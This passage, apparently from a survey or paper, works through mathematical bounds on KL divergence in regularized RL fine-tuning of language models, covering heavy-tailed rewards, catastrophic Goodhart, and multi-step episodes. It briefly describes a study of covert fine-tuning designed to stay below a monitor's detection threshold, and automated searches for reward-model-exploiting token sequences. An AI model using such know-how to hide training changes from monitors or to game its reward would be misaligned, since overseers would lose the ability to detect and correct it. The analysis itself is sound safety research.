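A policy can come fairly close to this extreme and still pass the comparison. Suppose that β = 0.05 and that the base policy passes a checker 1 percent of the time on every prompt. Suppose also that the trained policy is optimal on 99 percent of the prompts, which raises J by 0.76 on those prompts. On the remaining 1 percent, it always writes one wrong answer to which the base policy assigns probability exp(−1,500). The trained policy's average J is still slightly above the base policy's, and its average divergence is 19.6 nats, just within the limit.

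Since divergence is never negative, at most a fraction 1/k of the prompts, weighted by frequency, can have a divergence above k·R/β. A developer who needs a limit for a particular prompt, such as a request for dangerous information, would have to apply the comparison to that prompt separately.

The argument doesn't cover prompts outside the training set. Training can raise the average J on the training prompts and leave the network with any divergence on others. If deployment changes only the frequencies of the training prompts, and no prompt becomes more than k times as frequent as it was in training, the average divergence is at most k·R/β.

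### The circularity

To certify a trained model with the comparison argument, a developer has to check that J(π) is at least J(π0). The expected reward is easy to estimate by sampling outputs and scoring them, but J(π) also contains the term β·KL(π‖π0), so the check requires an estimate of the divergence itself. A developer who has that estimate no longer needs the bound R/β.

Rewriting the definition of J shows that no rearrangement can avoid the problem:

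KL(π‖π0) = [(E_π[r] − E_π0[r]) − (J(π) − J(π0))]/β.

For a given gain in reward, the change in J determines the divergence, and vice versa. An outside auditor who knows only the reward range, β and the trained model's average reward therefore cannot apply the bound, because it requires knowing that J rose during training. The auditor could accept the developer's assurance that it did, but that assurance depends on the developer's own measurements of divergence.

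Those measurements can also be wrong. In the earlier example, where π writes the improbable text y 0.38 percent of the time, a batch of 100 outputs has a 68 percent chance of not containing y. When y is missing, the estimated divergence is about 1.9 nats too low, and the batch contains no evidence that the pointwise ratio is out of bounds anywhere.

The solution is to prove J(π) ≥ J(π0), or the divergence bound directly, without measuring π. The proof could rely on a theorem about the learning algorithm, or on replacing the trained network with a sampler simple enough to analyze.

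### Regret theorems

A convergence theorem bounds the shortfall, J(π*) − J(π), after a given amount of training, while a regret theorem bounds the sum of the shortfalls over all rounds of learning. Either kind can prove that J(π) is at least J(π0) by showing that the shortfall is no more than J(π*) − J(π0).

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret theorem for a learner that chooses repeatedly among a finite number K of actions. The theorem assumes that every action's expected reward lies between 0 and 1, that the noise in the observed rewards has tails no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution, and that the learner knows the base policy. In each round, the learner estimates each action's reward by taking the average it has observed and adding a bonus, which is larger for actions it has tried less often. It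 clips these estimates to the interval from 0 to 1, tilts the base policy by them, and samples its next action from the tilted policy.

When 1/β is at most √(T/K), the total shortfall over T rounds is, with high probability, at most of order (K/β)·(log T)², ignoring logarithmic factors in K and in the permitted probability of failure. For smaller β, the bound is of order √(K·T·log T). In both cases the average shortfall per round goes to zero as T grows. Ji and colleagues also construct problems on which every algorithm has a total shortfall of order at least (K/β)·log T when regularization is strong, so their upper bound is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in that case.

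The range bound, however, does not depend on the theorem. Every policy the learner uses is an exact tilt of the base policy by reward estimates between 0 and 1, so its divergence from the base is at most 1/β from the first round on, however bad the estimates are. The pointwise bound holds too. The theorem adds a guarantee that the policies approach the tilt for the true reward.

This bound can't be applied directly to language models because K, the number of actions, is too large. With texts of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, K is about 10 to the power of 940. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid counting actions by assuming that the true reward function belongs to a known class of functions with values between 0 and 1. Their bound grows with the logarithms of the number of rounds and the size of the class, and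 with the class's eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier observations can still mispredict a new one. Such a bound can be useful even when the number of possible outputs is very large.

The remaining difficulty is computational. Ji and colleagues analyze a variant of the algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, and the approach requires sampling from the exact tilt for the current reward estimate. This is trivial to compute with a handful of actions, but for a language model it is the task that reinforcement learning is supposed to accomplish. The regret theorem assumes that this task has already been done.

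Theorems about imperfect rewards make the same assumption. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who trains on a cheap substitute reward, such as the score from a language-model judge, after correcting it with a limited number of expert labels. They bound the resulting policy's shortfall, measured with the true reward, by

C·V/(2β).

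Here V is the variance of the difference between the two rewards over the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labeling. C is the largest pointwise ratio of a tilted policy to that distribution, across the tilted policies for the substitute reward, the true reward, and all rewards in between.

If the experts label ordinary outputs of the base model, and both rewards have range at most R, then the pointwise bound gives C ≤ exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only when V is less than about one in a million. Dandapanthula and colleagues reduce C by drawing the outputs to be labeled from a different distribution, one that gives more weight to outputs that remain rare after training on the substitute. They acknowledge that treating the trained model as an exact tilt is a simplification. Their theorem therefore accounts for errors in the reward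 but not for training that stops early or goes wrong.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N involves no training. For each prompt, it draws N outputs independently from the base policy, scores them, and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/β). With N = 1 it is the base policy, and as N grows it approaches π*. Because the procedure is simple, one can bound its divergence from the base policy without measuring it.

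Consider an output y and the N − 1 other candidates Y_i drawn with it. The ratio of y's probability under soft best-of-N to its base probability is the average, over draws of the other candidates, of

N/(1 + Σ exp((r(Y_i) − r(y))/β)).

No reward is more than R below r(y), so each of the N − 1 terms in the sum is at least exp(−R/β). The ratio is therefore at most N/(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/β)) for every output. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the divergence bound that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove for rewards between 0 and R:

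KL ≤ log[N/(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/β))].

The bound is at most the smaller of log N and R/β. It is zero for N = 1 and approaches R/β as N grows. Since the calculation applies to each output separately, soft best-of-N also satisfies the pointwise bound: it makes no output more than N times or exp(R/β) times as likely as the base policy does. Aminian and colleagues note that their result holds for any bounded reward model, so the guarantee does not depend on whether the scores reflect what people want. As β approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-N, which always returns the highest-scoring candidate, and the bound becomes log N.

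Phan and colleagues prove the stronger theorem that, for every N, the divergence of soft best-of-N from the base policy is at most KL(π*‖π0). The proof requires this divergence to be finite but does not require a bounded reward. All the upper bounds on the optimum's divergence, including the sharp bound and the cap log(1/p), therefore also apply to soft best-of-N.

If the base model passes a checker 1 percent of the time and β = 0.1, we can calculate the exact divergence and compare it with both limits. The optimum's divergence is 4.56 nats.

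| N | Success rate | Exact divergence | Bound of Aminian and colleagues | Bound of Phan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |
| 16 | 14.8% | 0.27 | 2.77 | 4.56 |
| 100 | 63.2% | 2.26 | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 4.55 | 6.86 | 4.56 |

The bound from N and R/β is tighter for small N, and the bound from π* is tighter once N is large. A developer who cannot calculate KL(π*‖π0) can estimate a bound on the sampler's divergence from the normalized weights of the candidates.

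The proof rests on a contraction argument. Let w(y) = π*(y)/π0(y), and fix all the candidates except one, with t the sum of their values of w. If the procedure returns the remaining candidate, the distribution of that candidate, relative to the base policy, has the ratio

h(w) = c·w/(w + t),

where the constant c makes h average to 1 under π0. Subtracting w shows that h(w) − w has the same sign as a − w, where a = c − t is a positive number. Since h also increases with w and leaves a unchanged, it moves every ratio toward a without passing it.

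The KL divergence of a policy from π0 is the average of u·log u under π0, where u is the policy's ratio. Since u·log u is convex, subtracting its tangent line at a leaves a convex function with its minimum at a. Moving a ratio toward a therefore cannot increase this function. The average of the tangent line depends only on the average ratio, which is 1 for both w and h. The average of u·log u is thus no larger for h than for w, so the distribution with ratio h diverges from π0 by at most KL(π*‖π0). The output distribution of soft best-of-N is a mixture of such distributions over different draws of the other candidates. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture satisfies the same bound.

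Soft best-of-N guarantees a bound on divergence, but it can require a lot of computation. As Phan and colleagues recount, Chatterjee and Diaconis showed in 2018 that, under broad conditions, such sampling methods need on the order of exp(KL(π*‖π0)) candidates to approximate their target well. That is about 100 candidates per answer at 4.56 nats, in line with the table, and about 485 million at 20 nats. A smaller N keeps the divergence guarantee but gives up part of the reward. Some researchers have trained a single network to imitate ordinary best-of-N, which removes the need for repeated sampling. The theorem does not cover a network trained to imitate soft best-of-N, so a developer would still have to measure that network's divergence.

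## Proofs and counterexamples for unbounded rewards

Most of the previous bounds depend on the reward range R, which can be infinite. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, points out that a reward model usually ends in a linear layer, so its design doesn't limit the score.

The comparison argument still bounds the divergence by gain/β for every policy whose J is at least the base policy's, provided the base policy's average reward is finite. But the gain can now grow with the divergence, so β limits the divergence only if policies eventually stop gaining β units of reward for each additional nat. Whether they do depends on the upper tail of the reward, meaning how quickly the base policy's probability of a reward above t falls as t rises.

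### Rewards with an upper limit only

Some rewards have a highest value M but no lowest value. One example is the logarithm of the probability that a grading model assigns to an answer being correct, which is at most 0 and can be arbitrarily negative. The earlier limit on the gain, M − E_π0[r], does not involve the lowest reward, so it is still true that

KL(π‖π0) ≤ (M − E_π0[r])/β

for every policy π with J(π) ≥ J(π0). An upper limit is also enough for the optimum to exist.

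Suppose a developer wants shorter answers and sets the reward to minus the length in hundreds of tokens. If lengths under the base policy follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens, the average reward is −2 and the upper bound on the reward, M, is 0. At β = 0.5, the bound on the divergence is 4 nats. The optimal policy has an average length of 40 tokens and a divergence of 0.81 nats.

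Only the upper half of the pointwise bound still holds. Since log Z is at least E_π0[r]/β, no output becomes more than exp((M − E_π0[r])/β) times as likely. But an output with a very low reward can lose almost all its probability. In the example, a 2,000-token answer becomes less likely by a factor of more than exp(38). The guarantee that Wu and colleagues' learner keeps sampling every output therefore fails.

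If the base policy's average reward is minus infinity, the comparison argument gives no bound. The optimal policy's divergence from the base policy is still at most log(1/p_δ) + δ/β for every positive δ, where p_δ is the base probability of a reward within δ of M. The proof of that earlier bound doesn't depend on the lowest reward.

### Sub-Gaussian rewards

A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

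log E_π0[exp(λ·(r − E_π0[r]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every number λ.

The two sides are equal for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the condition roughly means that the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. By Hoeffding's lemma, every reward of range R satisfies the condition with σ = R/2.

We can now limit how much reward a given divergence can bring. The Gibbs variational principle, applied to the quantity λ·(r − E_π0[r]), shows that λ times the gain, minus KL(π‖π0), is at most the left-hand side of the definition. For positive λ it follows that

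gain ≤ λσ²/2 + KL(π‖π0)/λ.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL(π‖π0))/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π0)).

Mroueh proves the same inequality and concludes that no training algorithm can beat this limit, because the limit depends only on the reward's distribution under the base policy.

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, go on to subtract the penalty. For a policy with divergence K,

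J(π) ≤ E_π0[r] + σ√(2K) − βK.

The right-hand side rises to a peak of E_π0[r] + σ²/(2β) at K = σ²/(2β²), then falls. Harris and colleagues study an agent who secretly fine-tunes a model while a monitor tests its outputs for deviations from the original. They need only the peak, which limits the range they have to search for the agent's best β.

For our purposes the more useful point is where the right-hand side returns to E_π0[r], which is at K = 2σ²/β². Any policy with a larger divergence has a lower J than the base policy. Therefore

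KL(π‖π0) ≤ 2σ²/β²

for every policy with J(π) ≥ J(π0). With σ = R/2 this is R²/(2β²), the quadratic bound already proved for bounded rewards. With many prompts, σ² becomes the average over prompts of each prompt's own σ², and the bound applies to the average divergence.

If the reward is exactly normal under the base policy, with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises the mean reward by σ²/β, leaves the standard deviation unchanged and has a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Tilting the base policy twice as strongly raises the mean by 2σ²/β and gives a divergence of 2σ²/β², so J equals the base policy's. A suboptimal policy can therefore have four times the optimal policy's divergence and still have a J no lower than the base policy's. At σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the two divergences are 50 and 200 nats.

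For other sub-Gaussian rewards, even the optimum's divergence can exceed σ²/(2β²). Suppose the reward comes from a checker that the base model passes once in a million attempts. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian definition is then 0.19. At β = 0.06, the optimum's divergence is 12.8 nats, compared with 5.0 nats for σ²/(2β²) and 20.1 nats for the bound 2σ²/β². The optimum's divergence approaches this bound as successes become rarer, if β is kept just below the value at which the optimum starts to succeed often.

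When the reward is unbounded, there is no pointwise bound, because the probability ratio exp(r/β)/Z grows without limit as the reward rises. For example, if the reward is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ = 1, and β = 0.2, the outputs in the base policy's top millionth by reward make up about 60 percent of the optimal policy's outputs.

It is also hard to check that a reward is sub-Gaussian. If the reward is normally distributed under the base policy, with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum's average reward is 10 standard deviations above the base policy's. The base policy exceeds that level about once in 10²³ outputs. A histogram of 10,000 scores may look normal, but the bound depends on a part of the tail that sampling from the base policy will not reach in practice.

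### Exponential tails

If the probability of a reward above t falls like exp(−t/c), the average of exp(r/β) is finite only for β above c. The simplest case is a reward with an exponential distribution of mean 1, so that the base policy exceeds t with probability exp(−t). Then Z = β/(β − 1) for β above 1. Under the optimum the reward is again exponential, with mean β/(β − 1), and

KL(π*‖π0) = 1/(β − 1) − log(β/(β − 1)).

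We can also calculate the largest divergence of any policy that at least matches the base policy on J. Dymetman shows that a tilt of the base policy has the smallest divergence of all policies with the same average reward, so we can find this maximum by strengthening the tilt until J falls back to J(π0).

| β | Average reward of π* | KL(π*‖π0) | Largest divergence with J(π) ≥ J(π0) |
|---|---|---|---|
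| 5 | 1.25 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.90 | 3.81 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 7.60 | 37.4 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 95.4 | 649 |
| 1 or less | no optimum | no optimum | no limit |

A policy under which the reward is exponential with mean m has a divergence of m − 1 − log m from the base policy. At β = 1 its J is 1 + log m, which grows without limit as m increases, and for smaller β it grows faster. The objective therefore has no maximum, so a perfect optimizer would keep increasing the divergence forever.

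This reward has variance 1, so normalizing a reward model to unit variance, as Ziegler and colleagues do, does not guarantee that an optimum exists at β = 0.1.

Mroueh's inequality for sub-gamma rewards covers this case. A reward is sub-gamma with parameters σ and c if the left-hand side of the sub-Gaussian definition is at most λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ between 0 and 1/c. The gain from a divergence of K is then at most σ√(2K) + cK. Combining this with the comparison argument gives

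KL(π‖π0) ≤ 2σ²/(β − c)² for β above c.

For large K, each further nat can add about c units of reward, so the penalty outweighs the added reward only if β, the penalty per nat, exceeds c. An exponential reward with mean 1 has σ = c = 1. The bound is then 2 nats at β = 2, reasonably close to the true maximum of 1.26, but 200 nats at β = 1.1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a scale that connects these cases. On their scale, a reward has tail parameter θ if the probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/s)^θ), up to a factor of 2, for some constant s. Sub-Gaussian rewards have θ = 2 and exponential tails have θ = 1. Between the two the optimum exists for every β, but its divergence grows faster as β falls. If the density of the reward is proportional to exp(−|r|^θ/θ), the divergence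 for small β is approximately

(1/β)^(θ/(θ − 1))/θ.

The exponent θ/(θ − 1) is 2 for a normal reward, 3 for θ = 1.5 and 11 for θ = 1.1.

### Heavy tails and the size of the divergence

The reward's tail can fall more slowly than every exponential when θ is below 1. Such a reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that exp(a·t) times the probability of a reward above t goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive a. Power laws and lognormal distributions are examples.

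For such a reward, Z is infinite at every β, because it is at least exp(t/β) times the probability that the reward exceeds t. There is then no tilted optimum, and J has no upper limit. Capping the reward at T and tilting the base policy by the capped reward gives a policy whose J is at least β times the logarithm of the capped reward's partition function, which goes to infinity as T rises. Every policy therefore has an infinite shortfall, so theorems that guarantee a small shortfall cannot apply.

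The comparison with the base policy does not limit the divergence either. Take the base policy conditioned on a reward above t, and write P(r > t) for the base probability of that event. The conditioned policy has a divergence of log(1/P(r > t)) and an average reward above t, so

J > t − β·log(1/P(r > t)).

Conditioning the base policy on a reward above t gives a divergence of log(1/P(reward > t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, this logarithm is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of t. Both the divergence and the objective J (expected reward minus β times the divergence) therefore go to infinity as t rises, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reward under the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Even at β = 1,000, conditioning on a reward above 100,000 raises J from 1.5 to about 115,000, with a divergence of 34.5 nats.

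### High reward at almost no divergence

Other policies reach equally high rewards while staying very close to the base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They showed that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose divergence from the first is less than ε (Theorem 1).

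The proof shifts a small amount of probability into the tail. Set the base mean to 0, choose a number c and a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. Within the tail, and within the rest, all outputs keep their relative probabilities. The moved probability is about c/t and gains more than t in reward, so for large t the new mean is at least about c. The divergence is at most about

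(c/t)·log(1/P(r > t)).

Because the tail is heavy, for every positive a the logarithm is below a·t once t is large enough, so the divergence is below a·c. We can choose a as small as we like, so the divergence goes to zero while the gain stays near c or above. This holds for any c, so the gain can be as large as we like.

For the power law with P(r > t) = 1/t³, raising the probability of the tail to 1/√t gives the following values.

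| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Gain in reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

Theorem 2 shows that when rewards are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean reward, and the gain in mean reward goes to zero as the divergence does. The proof uses the fact that an exponential tilt of the base policy reaches a given mean reward with the smallest divergence. For sub-Gaussian rewards with parameter σ, the inequality gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) gives this bound with explicit constants.

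Theorem 3 extends the first result from reward distributions to language models. It assumes that each step only appends a token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every text by one of two factors, depending on whether its reward is above t. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between the corresponding reward distributions. A language model can produce the new distribution by giving each token its conditional probability given the text so far.

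The theorems matter most when the reward only approximates what the developer wants. Suppose the true utility is light-tailed but errors in the reward model make the measured reward heavy-tailed. Policies can then have arbitrarily high measured reward with near-zero divergence from the base policy (Theorem 3), while their true utility is barely higher than the base policy's (Theorem 2). Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. None of the three theorems requires the error to be independent of the utility.

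With heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed β no longer limits the divergence, and a small measured divergence no longer limits the reward. A developer who measures 0.0045 nats after training can conclude that the model's outputs are almost always like the base model's, but not that the reward has barely changed or that the rare exceptions are harmless.

Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to send both reward and divergence to infinity than to find the policies near zero divergence, which are only one family of high-scoring policies among many. In that case, the effect on utility depends on what the extreme outputs are like. In the online discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one commenter concludes that without independence, almost nothing can be predicted about utility.

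Kwa and colleagues think two changes to the objective make the low-divergence outcome more likely. One is to maximize a bounded function of the average reward, minus the penalty. Very high rewards then add little, and every near-optimal policy has a divergence close to zero. The other is to hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, the frequency of extreme outputs and the reward of those outputs. Once the average reward is large, the policy gains more from making the extreme outputs more extreme, at some loss of quality, than from making them less frequent. Kwa and colleagues think utility then probably stays near the base policy's, but they do not prove it.

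The paper's Theorem 4 gives a more hopeful result for light-tailed error and utility. If the two are independent and utility has no upper limit, the optimum's utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. This requires an optimum to exist at every small β, so the result doesn't cover exponential tails, even though they count as light.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1, defined as

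log(E_π0[(π/π0)^α])/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order 2 gives much more weight to large pointwise ratios than the KL divergence does. For the three policies in the table, it is 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8 nats, rising while the KL divergence falls. Limiting it to 1 nat would hold the gain for this power law to about 1.1. Zhang and colleagues also report experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, in which reward inflation was lower with higher-order Rényi penalties than with a KL penalty.

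A Rényi penalty with a fixed coefficient still does not bound the divergence. When the base policy is conditioned on a reward above t, its Rényi divergence of every order from the original base policy equals log(1/P(r > t)), as does its KL divergence. The penalized objective therefore still goes to infinity as t grows. Accordingly, the reward guarantee of Zhang and colleagues holds for a fixed limit on the divergence.

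### Finite sets of outputs

A language model with a maximum text length can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward is bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

The range bound therefore holds, but R may be unknown and very large, because the highest-scoring text may be one that nobody has sampled.

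The optimum can also depend on β in an unhelpful way. Suppose the reward follows the same power law as before but has a maximum of 1,000,000.

| β | KL(π*‖π0) | R/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 48.6 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 43.9 | 100 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 10 |

The range bound holds in every row, but raising β from 1 to 10,000 reduces the divergence by less than a fifth, because at all these values the optimum concentrates on outputs near the top of the range. Somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000, the penalty starts to outweigh the gain in reward, and the optimum returns almost entirely to the base policy. A developer who tried β = 1, 10 and 100 would see hardly any change in the divergence.

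### When an isolated high reward takes over

A similar jump can come from a single text. Let y be an output with base probability q. A policy that always writes y has a J of

J_y = r(y) − β·log(1/q).

Let J_rest be the highest J of any policy that never writes y. It equals β times the logarithm of the sum of π0·exp(r/β) over all the other outputs. Dividing the weight of y in the tilted optimum by that sum gives the odds of y:

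π*(y)/(1 − π*(y)) = exp((J_y − J_rest)/β).

The optimum therefore writes y more than half the time exactly when J_y is greater than J_rest, that is, when

r(y) − J_rest > β·log(1/q).

An isolated output y takes a substantial share of the probability only if its reward advantage is above, or at most a few multiples of β below, β times its negative log probability under the base policy. The advantage is y's reward minus the best J available without y, which is usually higher than the base policy's average reward.

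In the earlier example of a 200-token text, log(1/q) is 400 nats, so the text needs an advantage of 40 at β = 0.1. With an advantage of 39, the optimal policy produces it about once in 22,000 outputs, which adds about 0.02 nats to the divergence. At 41, the policy produces it almost always, and the divergence is about 400 nats. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the required advantage to 4.

If many texts share the high reward, q becomes their total probability. With 10^100 such texts, each as unlikely as the one above, log(1/q) falls from 400 to about 170, and the required advantage at β = 0.1 to about 17. A reward model flaw triggered by a common pattern therefore needs a much smaller advantage to affect the optimal policy than one triggered by a single exact string.

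At high rewards, this trade-off depends on the tail of the reward distribution. Restricting the base policy to outputs with a reward above t gives an expected reward of at least t and a KL penalty of β·log(1/P(r > t)). Under a normal distribution, the logarithm grows like t², so the penalty eventually exceeds the reward at every β. With an exponential tail, both terms grow in proportion to t, and the penalty grows faster only if β is above c. With a heavy tail, the reward eventually exceeds the penalty at every β.

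Harris and colleagues consider a base model that gives every possible next token a probability of at least γ, with texts of at most m tokens. No policy can then diverge from it by more than m·log(1/γ), whatever β is. For 200 tokens and γ of one in a million, that is about 2,763 nats. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the corresponding penalty, β·m·log(1/γ), to bound how far the best regularized value can fall below the highest attainable reward. In the same example with β = 0.1, the penalty is about 276 units of reward. If one text's reward exceeds every other's by more than that, the optimal policy must write it most of the time, however unlikely it was under the base model.

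Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that score highly under the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, with Llama 2-chat as the base policy. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with a base average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the base policy was about −1,340. A policy that produces this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise follows the base policy has a divergence of 13.35 nats, by the approximation α·log(α/q) with α = 0.01, but gains only about 0.02 in reward. By the criterion above, β would have to be below about 0.0014 before the optimal policy produced this sequence most of the time. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so another sequence could dominate at a larger β.

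## Proofs for tasks of many steps and for repeated training rounds

So far, each output has been a single choice with a single reward. An agent that searches the web or plays a game makes many choices in a row, may receive a reward after each one, and faces events it does not control. The range bound still holds for such an agent if R is the range of the total reward over an episode, from the first step to the last.

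### Rewards and penalties over an episode

If each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total ranges from 0 to H. With 50 steps and β = 0.1, the range bound is 500 nats. If the agent instead receives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end, the bound is 10 nats, however long the episode is.

Training code usually computes the penalty token by token. Zhao and colleagues write the objective for an H-step task as the expected sum of the rewards minus β times the expected sum of the per-step log-ratios log(π/π0). The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the per-step log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the episode. The average of this sum over episodes sampled from π is KL(π‖π0) for whole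 episodes. A model that answers five independent yes-or-no questions, each with the probabilities of the earlier example, has a divergence of 5 × 0.368 = 1.84 nats.

The KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities has to be averaged over histories that the trained policy produces. Averaging over texts from the base model gives a different number. The distribution of final answers, which may be all a user sees, diverges no more than the distribution of full episodes, because discarding part of an output cannot increase the KL divergence.

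J has the same form as before, so the comparison argument applies without change. Every policy with J(π) ≥ J(π0) has a divergence of at most gain/β, where the gain is now measured in total reward. This holds however the environment behaves.

### Deterministic transitions

The pointwise bound depends on the environment. In the simplest case, the current state and the action determine the next state, as when a model writes text without tools and the state is the text so far.

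Let the soft value V(s) be the highest regularized value that any policy can obtain from state s onward, and let

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

where s′ is the next state. Each step is then a one-step problem with reward Q, so the optimum at that step is the tilt π0(a|s)·exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Its log-ratio is

(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))/β.

When we add these up over an episode, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the value of the start is left, because the value after the last step is zero:

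log-ratio of the episode = (total reward − V(start))/β.

V(start) equals β·log Z, so the formula is the same as for a single output. V(start) lies between the lowest and highest total rewards, and no episode's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(R/β) in either direction. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves the upper limit, exp(H/β), for H steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

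Bounding each step separately gives a much looser bound. With h steps left, the log-ratio of the next action can be as large as h/β, and over H steps these limits add up to H(H + 1)/(2β). For 50 steps and β = 1 that is 1,275 nats, compared with 50 from bounding the sum directly. Liu notes that an earlier analysis by Hao and colleagues multiplies the single-step ratios and gets a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β).

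### Random transitions

If the next state is random, Q(s, a) contains the average of V over possible next states. The value of the state that actually occurs may be higher or lower, so the sum no longer cancels exactly. Each step leaves behind the average value minus the actual one. Writing Ξ for the sum of these differences, we get

log-ratio of the episode = (total reward − V(start) + Ξ)/β.

Each difference has mean zero under every policy, because a policy chooses the action but not what follows from it. Averaging over episodes of π* therefore removes Ξ:

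KL(π*‖π0) = (E_π*[total reward] − V(start))/β.

V(start) is at least the base policy's expected reward, so the right-hand side is at most gain/β, which is at most R/β. Liu proves that the shortfall identity, ε = β·KL(π‖π*), also holds for whole episodes, even for policies whose actions depend on the entire history.

The quadratic bound R²/(8β²) also still holds. As 1/β rises, the expected total reward under π* rises at a rate equal to the part of the total reward's variance that comes from the policy's choices. This part is at most the full variance, which is at most R²/4, so the earlier integral gives the same bound.

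But the distribution over episodes under π* is no longer the base policy's distribution tilted by exp(r/β). That tilt would also make lucky events in the environment more likely, which no policy can do, so the pointwise bound fails. Suppose an agent may attempt a task up to ten times. Before each attempt it can give up, and the base policy does so half the time. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and a success ends the episode with a reward of 1. Giving up or failing ten times earns 0.

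At β = 1, the pointwise bound would limit the ratio for every episode to exp(1), or about 2.7. But an episode of ten failed attempts in a row is about 17 times as likely under π* as under the base policy, even though it earns the lowest possible reward. π* is more likely to make each of the ten attempts, and the failures don't offset this because an attempt is equally likely to fail under either policy. The episode occurs about once in a million episodes under the base policy and once in 63,000 under π*, so it adds little to the divergence, which is only 0.09 nats.

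### Episodes of random length

In Liu's main setting, the length of an episode is also random. There are finitely many states and actions, the mean reward of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the episode ends with probability 1/H after every step. Ending episodes this way is equivalent to discounting later rewards by a factor of 1 − 1/H per step. The average length is H whatever the agent does, but an episode can be arbitrarily long, so the total reward has no upper limit and R/β is infinite. The comparison argument still gives KL(π*‖π0) ≤ H/β, because the expected total reward cannot exceed H.

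No such limit exists for single episodes. Liu's example has one state and two actions, both of which return to it. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the base policy chooses each half the time. The optimal policy chooses the rewarded action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), so an episode of N rewarded actions is (2p)^N times as likely as under the base policy. At β = 1, p is 0.731 and each rewarded action multiplies the ratio by 1.46. After 20 of them the ratio is about 2,000, and it keeps growing with N. Yet the divergence is only 0.11 nats per step, or 1.1 nats per episode at an average length of 10 steps, well within the bound of 10.

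Theorem 8 of the same paper gives a replacement for the pointwise bound. It holds in this setting for every base policy and every β. If a set of episodes has probability p* under the optimum and p0 under the base policy, then

p0 ≥ exp(−2.75·H/β)·(p*)^(1 + 6H/β).

Solving for p* gives a limit on how common a rare event can become. If an event occurs once in a million episodes under the base policy, the theorem limits it to about 2 in 10,000 under the optimum when H/β = 0.1. When H/β = 1, the limit is 21 percent, while the pointwise bound for a deterministic task with a fixed number of steps would give 2.7 in a million. The theorem therefore constrains rare errors only weakly unless β is well above H.

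The proof bounds the Rényi divergence of order 1 + β/(6H) between the two distributions over episodes. It starts from the formula with Ξ and shows that neither the length of an episode nor Ξ is large often enough to make this divergence infinite. Using a chain of try-or-quit decisions like the one above, Liu also shows that for β ≥ H the exponent must exceed 1 by at least a constant times H/β. This constant is about 0.045, compared with 6 in the theorem, so the true exponent may exceed 1 by much less than the proven one does.

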